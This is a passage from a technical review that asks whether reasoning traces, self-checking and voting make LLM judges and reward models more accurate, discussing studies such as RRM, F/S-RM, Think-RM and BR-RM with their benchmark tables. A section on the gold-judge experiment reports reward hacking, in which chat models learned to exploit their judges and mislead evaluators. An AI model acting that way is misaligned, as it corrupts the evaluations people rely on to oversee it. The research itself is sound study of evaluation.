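That reassurance depends on the scoring rule. Villuri and colleagues evidently count each order separately, since their accuracies would otherwise be too high for the flip rates. Under JudgeBench's own rule for pairwise judges, every flip is an error. With the letters X and Y as verdicts, Qwen3-8B flipped on 73.1% of pairs when every verdict was taken from the first token, and on 51.1% when it was allowed to write on the pairs where it wasn't ready to give a verdict. Its accuracy under JudgeBench's rule could therefore be at most 26.9% with the first method and 48.9% with the second. A researcher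 who used the first-token method for the silent judge and normal generation for the reasoning judge could mistake part of that difference for a benefit of reasoning.

Letting the judge in the no-reasoning condition write until it states a verdict creates the opposite problem, because it can reason before answering. If it does, a comparison will understate the effect of reasoning. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B failed to answer with the single character requested on about half the JudgeBench pairs, in at least one order of the responses. When a judge did begin with a letter, it then reasoned its way to the other one on up to 5.5% of pairs.

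The study's main result rests on Qwen3 alone, because the other two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, nearly always began their answers with a letter. No judge had more than 8 billion parameters. A judge trained partly to answer with its first token, like F/S-RM in its fast mode, should be less affected.

### Hard pairs and strong models

Even if experimenters could count only real checks and read every verdict correctly, comparing a judge's traces with and without checks would still be misleading, because judges tend to check more on hard pairs. In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones, and it checks itself on 30% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones.

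| | Easy pairs right | Hard pairs right | All pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 276 of 300 (92%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 836 of 1,100 (76.0%) |
| Without reflection | 630 of 700 (90%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 760 of 900 (84.4%) |

Accuracy is 2 points higher with reflection on easy pairs and 5 points higher on hard ones, but 8.4 points lower when the two groups are pooled. If pairs of the same difficulty are otherwise alike, a judge would get 81.0% right if it always reflected and 77.5% if it never did, so reflection raises accuracy by 3.5 points.

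Comparisons across models tend to mislead in the other direction. Suppose two judges each look at the same 1,000 pairs. The stronger one has a base model trained on worked solutions and reflects on 60% of pairs, while the weaker one has an ordinary base model and reflects on 20%. Suppose also that reflection slightly lowers accuracy in both, so the stronger judge gets 84% right when it reflects and 86% when it doesn't, and the weaker one gets 74% and 76%. Overall, the stronger judge scores 84.8% and the weaker 75.6%, so the judge that reflects three times as often leads by more than nine points. Pooling all 2,000 traces also makes reflection look helpful, with 81.5% right with reflection and 79.3% without, but only because the stronger judge reflects more often.

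Published comparisons between reasoning judges and other models have this second structure, and so does the comparison of RRM with its base model. A sceptic can therefore explain why accurate judges reflect more without assuming that reflection ever corrected a verdict.

### Where a response can be checked

A view between the two camps is that reasoning helps when the judge can check a response, and otherwise does little or makes its judgements worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to stating this view in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They ran Qwen3 models of three sizes with reasoning on and off, so differences in base model, data or teachers can't explain the results. Accuracy rose most, and for the least extra computation, in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it rose little and sometimes fell.

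Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found three patterns. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps or check that a solution was consistent. It was redundant when the better response was obvious on the surface, as it often was with short factual answers. It was harmful when the judge broadened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. These cases are illustrative examples rather than counts, so they suggest a mechanism but don't measure its effect.

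The results for Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge mostly fit. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Domain | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench | Reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench | Maths | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench | Coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench | Maths | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
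| RM-Bench | Code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench | Safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| RewardBench | Chat | 88.1 | 94.4 | +6.3 |
| RewardBench | Chat hard | 84.2 | 85.0 | +0.8 |
| RewardBench | Safety | 86.3 | 89.5 | +3.2 |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 89.1 | 94.8 | +5.7 |

Given the knowledge row, the view is more plausible if "can be checked" means that the judge can work out the answer from what is in front of it. JudgeBench's knowledge questions have definite right answers, but a judge with no search engine can't look them up. It can redo a calculation and catch a slip, whereas recalling a fact a second time draws on the same memory as the first. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 63.6% to 58.0% on these questions when it wrote a trace. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model with the Qwen base scores 70.1% on them, ahead of the reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort,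 which scores 67.5%. On coding, o3-mini gets every pair right, while the scalar model gets 73.8%.

This explanation fits ordinary conversation less well. Few chat prompts have an answer to work out, yet the gain on RewardBench's chat prompts is slightly larger than on its reasoning prompts. RM-R1's advantage over verdict-only training was also largest on RMB's everyday prompts. A trace may help on such prompts by making the judge go through what the user asked for, which is a different kind of checking from working out the answer to a maths or code problem.

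*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how consistent judges' verdicts remained when the judges were told to give no explanation. On easy pairs, where the middle view implies that an explanation is dispensable, many judges became less consistent, including strong ones. On hard pairs, the weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. A judge can be consistently wrong, so these results don't show how accuracy changed. But if the pattern carries over to accuracy, what a trace adds depends on the strength of the judge as well as on whether the response can be checked.

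## Whether reasoning helps when the model and the data are held fixed

A fair test of what a reasoning trace adds would train two copies of one model on the same preference pairs, one to reason before its verdict and the other to answer immediately. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a test of this kind, comparing RRM with a model called DirectJudge that answers immediately. Both use the same base models, preference data and inputs, so a better base model or a larger dataset can't explain a difference between them.

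### Judges trained as twins

The table gives their RewardBench scores in percent. The last column averages the chat, hard chat and safety scores, leaving out the reasoning category (maths and code).

| Judge | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 88.8 |
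| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 79.6 |

With 32 billion parameters, RRM scores 0.8 points higher than DirectJudge overall, but its lead comes entirely from maths and code. On the other three categories, DirectJudge is ahead, averaging (96.1 + 85.1 + 89.5) / 3 = 90.2 to RRM's (94.7 + 81.1 + 90.7) / 3 = 88.8. DirectJudge also leads on these three categories with 7 billion parameters, by 80.4 to 79.6.

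The larger RRM loses 4.0 points on hard chat, while the smaller one loses 4.8 points on safety and is slightly ahead on both kinds of chat. RewardBench has 456 hard-chat pairs and 740 safety pairs, so if the twins made their mistakes independently, these losses would be about 1.6 and 2.5 standard errors. That is fairly weak evidence that reasoning does harm, especially as neither loss appears at both sizes. The gains of 7.4 and 10.5 points on maths and code are much too large to be due to chance.

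On PandaLM Test, where people judged qualities such as clarity and formality, RRM leads slightly, by 78.8% to 76.7% among the larger judges and 72.9% to 70.3% among the smaller ones. So a trace may help a little with subjective preferences too, even though it shows no average benefit on RewardBench's chat and safety prompts.

Two features of the experiment probably favour RRM. First, its base models had already learned from R1 to work through problems in long traces, a skill that DirectJudge has little chance to use because it answers at once. A base model without that history might gain less from reasoning. Second, RRM's developers trained it with reinforcement learning but don't specify whether they did the same for DirectJudge or used ordinary supervised training. If they used supervised training, the two models differ in training method as well as in whether they reason before answering.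 If they used reinforcement learning, DirectJudge may have learned less from each pair, because 16 samples of a bare verdict will often all agree and so provide no training signal.

Wu and colleagues come closer to comparing a single judge with and without a reasoning trace, because F/S-RM's fast and slow modes share all their weights. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt switches the judge from fast to slow.

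| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fast | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| 4B, slow | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| 8B, fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| 8B, slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Slow mode beats fast mode in all six comparisons, but it also had more training. The reinforcement learning that followed the supervised stage trained only the traces and changed the fast-mode scores by at most 0.7 points, so fast mode in effect had only the supervised stage.

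Wu and colleagues' ablations allow a more even comparison between the slow 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone and a fast one given only the supervised stage. Both had one stage of training, with the same base model and the same 20,000 pairs. The slow judge scored 0.2 points lower on RewardBench (87.6% against 87.8%), 3.3 higher on RM-Bench (83.4% against 80.1%) and 6.3 higher on JudgeBench (70.7% against 64.4%). Compared with the headline gaps, its advantage disappears on RewardBench, shrinks by more than half on RM-Bench and mostly remains on JudgeBench. With 4 billion parameters, the slow judge scored 3.8 and 7.2 points higher on the first two benchmarks but 11.8 lower on JudgeBench, where it often failed to reach a verdict. The training methods still differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace either, but they suggest that the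 headline gaps partly reflect extra training.

A difference in accuracy also doesn't show how many verdicts change. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge made 700 judgements in each mode. The slow mode was right and the fast mode wrong on 180 of them, and the reverse was true for 127, so reasoning lost about seven correct verdicts for every ten it gained. The ratio was better on RewardBench (671 gained, 402 lost) and better still on RM-Bench (952 gained, 331 lost). Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the slow mode samples its trace and a second trace on the same pair might end in the other verdict.

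### Turning thinking mode on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing a reasoning trace, so researchers can compare the two modes without training anything. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares them for three small models on RewardBench, using the same prompt in both modes and showing every pair of responses in both orders. The figures are percentages.

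| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, and by 10.5 points on average for the largest model. In Jayarao and colleagues' figures, the gap is wider on reasoning prompts than on hard chat at every model size, although they describe hard chat as the category with the widest gap. On safety, the gains were only 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points for the three model sizes.

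The effect of model size depends on the category. On ordinary chat, the gain from a reasoning trace shrinks from 19 points to 1 as the models grow, because the largest model is right 95% of the time without one. On hard chat, the gain grows from 2 points to nearly 19, because the smallest model performs at about chance with or without a trace. A trace seems to help most on pairs that a model can judge only by working through them, and those pairs differ from model to model.

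Part of the gain comes from the model being less swayed by the order of the responses. On reasoning prompts, swapping the two responses changed the largest model's verdict on 23.6% of pairs with thinking off and 3.6% with it on. A judge that changes its verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders, so a 20-point drop in changed verdicts should raise accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the 19-point gain. On hard chat prompts, the same calculation accounts for less than 4 of the 19 points, so most of the gain must come from pairs that the model judged wrongly in both orders with thinking off. These figures are rough because Jayarao and colleagues measured the changes on a sample of 1,000 pairs.

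They also tried other ways of helping the non-thinking model, and the results bear on what the trace contributes. Combining several quick answers, at three times the computation of one, raised the largest model's accuracy on reasoning prompts by only 0.7 points. Thinking raised it by 19.0 with about 2.5 times the computation. So spending more computation isn't enough, at least if it goes into repeating the same quick judgement. (The ratio of 2.5 looks small beside the 230-fold difference in time that Wu and colleagues measured, probably because both modes have to process the same long prompt, which takes many operations but little time.)

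A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped much more, raising accuracy by 8.6 points on reasoning prompts and 10.3 on hard chat, about half the gain from thinking in each case. This fits the idea that a trace helps partly by giving the judge a worked answer to compare the responses with, although Claude's answers were presumably better than a 4-billion-parameter model's own. On safety, accuracy was 95.3% with a written rubric and 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric spelling out what counts as a proper refusal, which is a matter of policy that a judge can't deduce from the responses.

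Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and drew a more guarded conclusion, having seen little benefit and some harm on safety and knowledge questions. Their results are more compatible with those of Jayarao and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. Both groups found large gains in maths and code, and the tiny safety gains that Jayarao and colleagues found are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results. The remaining disagreement is largely about knowledge. RewardBench has no separate knowledge category, but Zhang and colleagues also used JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, which test whether a judge knows the facts. They also found that choosing the better mode for each pair helped less as the models got larger, since the larger models judged better without a reasoning trace.

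Neither study trained its model to judge without thinking. Qwen3's developers taught it to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers and did not specifically train it to pick the better of two responses in a single step. Training a model to judge seems to improve its judgments without thinking more than its judgments with it. Jayarao and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B averages 79.1% on RewardBench without thinking and 89.7% with it. F/S-RM, trained from the same model on preference pairs, scores 85.9% in its fast mode and 90.5% in its slow mode. The gap falls from 10.6 points to 4.6, almost entirely because the fast score is higher, though the two projects used different prompts and probably weighted the categories differently. Researchers who turn thinking off in a model that wasn't trained to judge are therefore likely to overestimate how much a trained judge needs to reason.

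In a related experiment, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason about images. People compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as logic or conciseness, and models then did the same. For maths, science and puzzle prompts, the study kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge couldn't pick the better response just by solving the problem. This removes the advantage that reasoning judges have on most benchmarks.

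On these pairs, Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, with reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and charts. All three were better than the original model at solving problems, but they were not better judges. They also detected trade-offs less often. For example, if people find one response more logical and the other more concise, a judge misses the trade-off when it picks the same response on both criteria. The original model detected at least one trade-off on 66.1% of the prompts that had any.

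That result suggests that training a model to find the one right answer can make it worse at weighing several qualities against each other. However, it comes from only 109 prompts with conflicts. The models also differ from the original in their training data, and the experiment did not compare the same model with thinking on and off, so the result is more about training for reasoning than about writing a reasoning trace.

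### When a short explanation makes scores worse

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, seem to find the opposite of Jayarao and colleagues' result. They tested four judges, GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without an instruction to explain before judging. When the judges scored responses and the researchers took the mean of the score distribution, the judges did better without explaining in 30 of 40 cases.

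When a model is about to write a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Most users take the most likely score, the mode. The mean weights every score by its probability, so it can separate responses that tie on the mode. In a hypothetical example, a judge gives response A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The mode is 7 for both, but the mean is 7.45 for A and 6.6 for B, so A wins.

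Wang and colleagues give half credit for a tie, and nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time without an explanation, the mode produced a tie on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs the mean was right 69% of the time, 19 points better than half credit. That improvement would raise overall accuracy by 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1, from 72.2% to 79.3%. With GPT-4o, the mode tied on 17% of pairs and using the mean raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Across all the formats they tried, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

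An explanation removes much of the information that the mean relies on. Once the judge has written that a response contains a serious error and deserves a low score, the next token is nearly certain to be a low number, even if the judge could just as easily have overlooked the error. The uncertainty is now in which explanation the judge writes, and a single explanation doesn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues call this sharpening. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

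For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when researchers used the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when they used the mode. Much of the harm from explanations therefore depends on how researchers calculate the score. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting scores could recover some of the lost information, but Wang and colleagues used one explanation per judgement.

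The result also doesn't carry over to judges that simply name a winner, as RRM and F/S-RM do. For these, the explanation helped all three smaller judges on both test sets. With the mean, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with an explanation and 68.6% without. GPT-4o did better without one on RewardBench, by 90.5% to 88.6%, but better with one on MT-Bench, a set of answers with human votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that naming a winner is hard for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than the loss of information hurts, whereas scoring each response is already an intermediate step.

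These judges wrote brief explanations and were not trained to reason at length before a verdict. A few sentences may commit a judge to a score without letting it work out whether a solution is right. The 30 cases are good evidence against asking an ordinary chat model for a quick justification before a score, but they provide little evidence about whether a long reasoning trace helps on a maths problem.

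### Judges that reason only when unsure

If a reasoning trace helps on some pairs but makes no difference or hurts on others, a judge should be able to skip it on many pairs without losing accuracy. Several groups have built judges that do this.

F/S-RM uses the probabilities for its first token to determine whether to write a reasoning trace. One measure is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdict letters, and the other is the total probability of all other tokens. It writes a trace only if both measures show less confidence than their averages for pairs it judged correctly in training. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.0% on RewardBench, 87.9% on RM-Bench and 73.0% on JudgeBench, within 0.6 points of the judge that always writes a trace on each. It used 39% fewer tokens than that judge on RewardBench, 22% fewer on RM-Bench and only 6% fewer on JudgeBench.

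On a large share of RewardBench pairs, writing a reasoning trace makes no difference to overall accuracy, while on JudgeBench's harder pairs the judge is rarely sure enough to skip it. Across the three benchmarks, the judge stopped at its quick verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 cases and was wrong in 214 of those, or 3.8%. This method can't correct such errors, because the judge doesn't reason when it is confident in its quick verdict.

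Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use agreement instead of confidence. Their judge, E-GRM, produces several quick answers with different sampling settings and accepts the most common one if at least 80% agree. Otherwise it writes several reasoning traces and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark items they examined passed the agreement test. Agreement has the same weakness as confidence, because a judge that always favours the longer response will give the same answer every time.

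Zhang and colleagues train a separate router, RACER, to choose between the modes so as to maximise accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget. The benefit of reasoning varies so much between subjects that a router tuned on one mixture of prompts might do badly on another, so they train RACER for a less favourable mixture than the one in its training data. Each training example with reward r gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − r)/τ), where r̄ is the average reward and τ controls how much the weights vary with reward. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so with τ = 1 a wrongly judged pair counts about 2.7 times as much as a rightly judged one. A similar weighting makes expensive pairs count more towards the budget. In their tests, RACER got more accuracy for its cost than the other routers when the mixture of prompts changed.

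These systems support the view that a reasoning trace helps on a minority of pairs or slightly more than half, depending on the benchmark. But they were built to save computation, and none of them separates the effect of rechecking or comparing responses from the effect of writing a trace at all.

### One gold judge for every label

The labels in the experiments so far come from people, programs and language models, each with different kinds of error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, removed that variation by using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge throughout. It labelled the training data for smaller judges and evaluated the models later trained with those judges. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with gpt-oss-120b, whether or not people would agree with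 it.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 responses that the gold judge had scored from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised training to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's traces and scores, and were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score that is off by three points earns 0.89. The reinforcement learning mainly reduced broken outputs, such as traces that never stopped, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

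Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Before training, all the Qwen3 models except the smallest agreed with the gold judge more when they reasoned. The smallest often skipped the reasoning trace even in thinking mode. The gap was much smaller after training. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge rose from 41.7 to 87.8, between the reasoning judges with 4 billion (85.9) and 8 billion parameters (89.3).

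The gap didn't close in the same way when the judges picked the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues tested this format with an 8-billion-parameter model, again using the gold judge's choices as labels.

| Qwen3-8B, pairwise | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8 | 85.0 | 5.2 |
| After training | 90.0 | 94.8 | 4.8 |

The gap hardly changed in points after training, but it grew as a share of errors. Reasoning removed about a quarter of the non-reasoning judge's mistakes before training and nearly half afterwards. One likely reason for the contrast between pairwise and pointwise judges is that a pointwise judge has to learn how the gold judge assigns scores such as 5 or 7, while a pairwise judge has no scale to learn. An untrained pointwise judge could rank responses sensibly and still use the scale differently, and ordinary supervised training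 can correct that without reasoning.

#### What happened when the judges trained other models

Judges with similar agreement scores had very different effects when used for training. Liu and colleagues used them to provide rewards while training three small chat models with reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps. For the pointwise judges, the reward was the mean of the score distribution. The gold judge then graded the chat models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

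Under the non-reasoning judges, the chat models' rewards climbed towards the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's marks rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's marks kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Even the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did better than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, which had agreed with the gold judge more closely on the held-out examples.

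The pairwise judges showed the same pattern. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same prompt that it beat. Since every response had to be compared with every other, training took roughly six times as long, and Liu and colleagues tried this method with only one size of judge and one chat model.

However, high scores from the gold judge didn't mean the responses were good. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the best-scoring chat models had learned to mislead judges, including the gold judge and a different model that scores a popular benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning judges imitated the gold judge more faithfully when chat models were trained against them, but not that they were better at judging quality. The reasoning judges also seem to have copied some of the gold judge's weaknesses.

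#### Teacher, rubric and length

The comparison also has the same weakness as RM-R1's test with two copies of one model, because only the reasoning judges were trained on their teacher's traces.

To test how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone. Agreement fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 with 4 billion parameters, and from 89.3 to 86.0 with 8 billion. But chat models trained with these judges got high rewards from them and poor marks from the gold judge, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. Untrained Qwen3 judges with thinking mode on also produced very little improvement. Writing a trace was therefore not enough to produce the large difference in training, and the judges also needed to have learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

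Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning judge more help from the same teacher. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received it both during its own training and while it trained the chat models. Its agreement rate rose from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above that of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, yet the chat models still learned to exploit it. This makes it less likely that just any kind of knowledge from the teacher would let non-reasoning judges do as well as reasoning ones. But a rubric teaches much less about judging than the gold judge's traces do, because the gold judge wrote each rubric without seeing a response, while its traces show how it assessed particular responses and where it found fault.

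Finally, they varied how long the gold judge reasoned and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the traces from each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens in the trace | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step up in effort makes the trace about five times as long, and the second step raises agreement about half as much as the first. The low-effort judge led to the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better chat models, but neither matched the high-effort judge on average. To keep the labels comparable, Liu and colleagues used only examples on which the gold judge gave the same score as it did at high effort, which left 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for the others. But the 982-token training traces still contained far more of the gold judge's reasoning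 than the 43-token ones, so the high-effort judge's advantage could come from longer reasoning at test time, from the additional reasoning in its training data, or from both.

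## Whether self-checking corrects verdicts

Longer traces tend to contain more rechecking, so judges that reason for longer may be more accurate because they catch their own mistakes. Rechecking can raise accuracy only when it changes the verdict. If a judge writes that response B looks better and then confirms this over another 500 tokens, the rechecking has not made it more accurate.

The value of rechecking a provisional verdict is therefore a matter of simple bookkeeping:

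net gain = share of verdicts changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Suppose a judge's first verdict is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. Rechecking overturns 60 of the 200 wrong verdicts and 40 of the 800 right ones. This changes 10% of the verdicts and raises accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Suppose the first verdict is right on a share p of pairs, and rechecking overturns a share a of the wrong verdicts and a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)a − pb, which is positive only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). If the first verdict is right 80% of the time, rechecking improves accuracy only if it overturns wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. At 90%, the ratio must exceed nine, so rechecking has to be more selective when the first verdict is more accurate.

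The formula leaves out any checking that happens before the first verdict. If a judge corrects a mistake in its own worked solution, the benefit is a better first verdict. Such checking could be valuable even for a judge that never reversed a verdict.

Filling in the formula requires finding the provisional verdicts in a judge's traces and scoring them against the labels. *Reward Reasoning Model* and Hong and colleagues report accuracy only for final verdicts, so the evidence from judges is indirect. It comes from comparing judges that probably recheck more with judges that probably recheck less.

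### Training on longer traces

Hong and colleagues built their judge, Think-RM, on the assumption that longer reasoning traces contain more self-reflection. They took about 10,000 pairs with human preferences and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write ten traces for each. They dropped the pairs on which all ten verdicts were wrong and kept the longest correct trace for each of the remaining 6,000 or so. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate those traces, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

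They also trained a judge on the shortest correct traces. The judge trained on the longest ones was more accurate on every benchmark, and it also wrote more. The comparison is useful because both judges had the same base model and teacher. But a trace can be long because it rechecks, works through a problem in more detail, or compares the responses on more points. The longest traces also gave that judge more of the teacher's text to learn from.

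They also compared one long trace with many short ones. They trained a second judge on the short explanations that QwQ-32B wrote after it finished reasoning, and had that judge vote 16 times on each pair. Accuracy is in percent, and token counts are averages per pair.

| Judge | RewardBench | Tokens | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation, one verdict | 78.3 | 453 | 67.5 | 401 |
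| Short explanation, 16 votes | 79.3 | 6,767 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Long trace, supervised training only | 85.4 | 2,267 | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Long trace, then reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 1,423 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the votes, since neither judge had reinforcement learning. The judge with long traces is more than six points ahead on both benchmarks and uses at most half as many tokens, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain. On RewardBench, almost all of the gain comes from hard chat and from maths and code. On held-out pairs from the collection used for training, long traces didn't help by themselves. They scored 74.9%, compared with 76.1% for a single short explanation.

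It is less clear that reflection produced the lead. The short explanations give QwQ's conclusions but omit most of its reasoning, so the two judges differ in how much they reason as well as in how much they recheck.

The results in the last row don't fit well with the view that more rechecking is better. Reinforcement learning cut the traces by 37% on RewardBench and 44% on RM-Bench, while accuracy rose by about a point on one benchmark and stayed level on the other. On the held-out pairs, the traces became 24% shorter and accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.5%. Hong and colleagues describe the removed text as redundant steps inherited from the teacher. If so, much of the extra length in the longest traces wasn't needed at the time of judging.

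### Forcing a second look

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made rechecking compulsory. They thought reasoning judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none closely, so their judge, branch-and-rethink (BR-RM), works in two turns.

In the first turn, the judge reads the prompt and both responses and picks a few criteria (2.5 on average on RM-Bench) from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety. It also writes a short analysis of each response that notes possible faults. In the second turn, it rereads and compares the responses with those criteria and possible faults in mind, then gives its verdict. It uses a built-in ranking of what matters most for each kind of task, which puts correctness before clarity on a factual question. Training rewards both turns based only on the final verdict and heavily penalizes breaking the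 format.

The ablations remove one part at a time. On RMB, the full 14-billion-parameter judge scored 74.7%. It scored 71.0% without the second turn, and 71.9% when the second turn used a generic instruction to re-evaluate instead of chosen criteria. A judge that did everything in a single turn also lost accuracy. The differences were much smaller on RewardBench, where no simplified version of the 8- or 14-billion-parameter judge lost more than 1.2 points.

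These results favour a directed second look over a vague one. They are weaker evidence on whether the second look corrects mistakes, because the first turn ends in an analysis and may not contain a verdict. Jiao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy without the second turn to the judge giving too much weight to small flaws and lacking an overall view. If so, the second turn helps by weighing the faults that the first turn found, which is closer to comparison than to self-correction. Removing the second turn takes away both the side-by-side comparison and the rereading. It presumably also shortens the output, so some of the loss could come from having fewer tokens to reason in.

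Jiao and colleagues also trained versions of the larger judge with one, three and four turns, and on all three of their benchmarks accuracy peaked at two turns and then fell. They suggest that a judge asked to verify repeatedly begins to imagine subtle errors or drifts away from the original question. They don't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the two-turn judge already averages 84.2%. At that level, another turn raises accuracy only if the judge overturns wrong verdicts at more than five times the rate it overturns right ones.

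This seems to conflict with the findings that accuracy rises with RRM's token limit and that results in the gold-judge study were better at higher reasoning effort. However, a token limit only caps how much a judge can write. A judge that has finished can stop early, whereas a compulsory third turn makes it reconsider a verdict it has already reached.

Judges recheck more after reinforcement learning, but this is evidently poor evidence that rechecking is useful, because such training can also remove useful habits. When Jiao and colleagues dropped the format checks and still rewarded correct verdicts, the judge learned to skip its reasoning and output only the verdict, and it scored lower.

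### Spending the tokens on votes

A judge can use the tokens to vote across several traces instead of rechecking one. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, taking 16 votes raised RRM-7B's score on RewardBench by 2.6 points and RRM-32B's by only 0.7. RRM-7B gained 4.4 points on ordinary chat and 3.8 on maths and code, but only 1.1 on hard chat and 0.6 on safety.

Voting helps when a judge's errors are random. If a judge picks the right response in 70% of its traces on some pair, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. If it picks the right one in 40% of its traces, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on that pair. RRM-32B is wrong on 8.8% of RewardBench pairs with a single trace and on 8.1% with 16 votes, so it makes most of its remaining errors in most of its traces.

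Rechecking that only judges the pair again should run into the same limit. To do better, it has to bring in something the first attempt lacked, such as a calculation done by another method or a line of the prompt that the judge had overlooked. The directed second turn in BR-RM is an attempt at this. On RewardBench, it adds about a point at most to the 14-billion-parameter judge's score, roughly what RRM-32B gains from voting. This comparison is rough because the judges differ in base model and data, and voting with 16 full traces takes far more compute than one additional turn.

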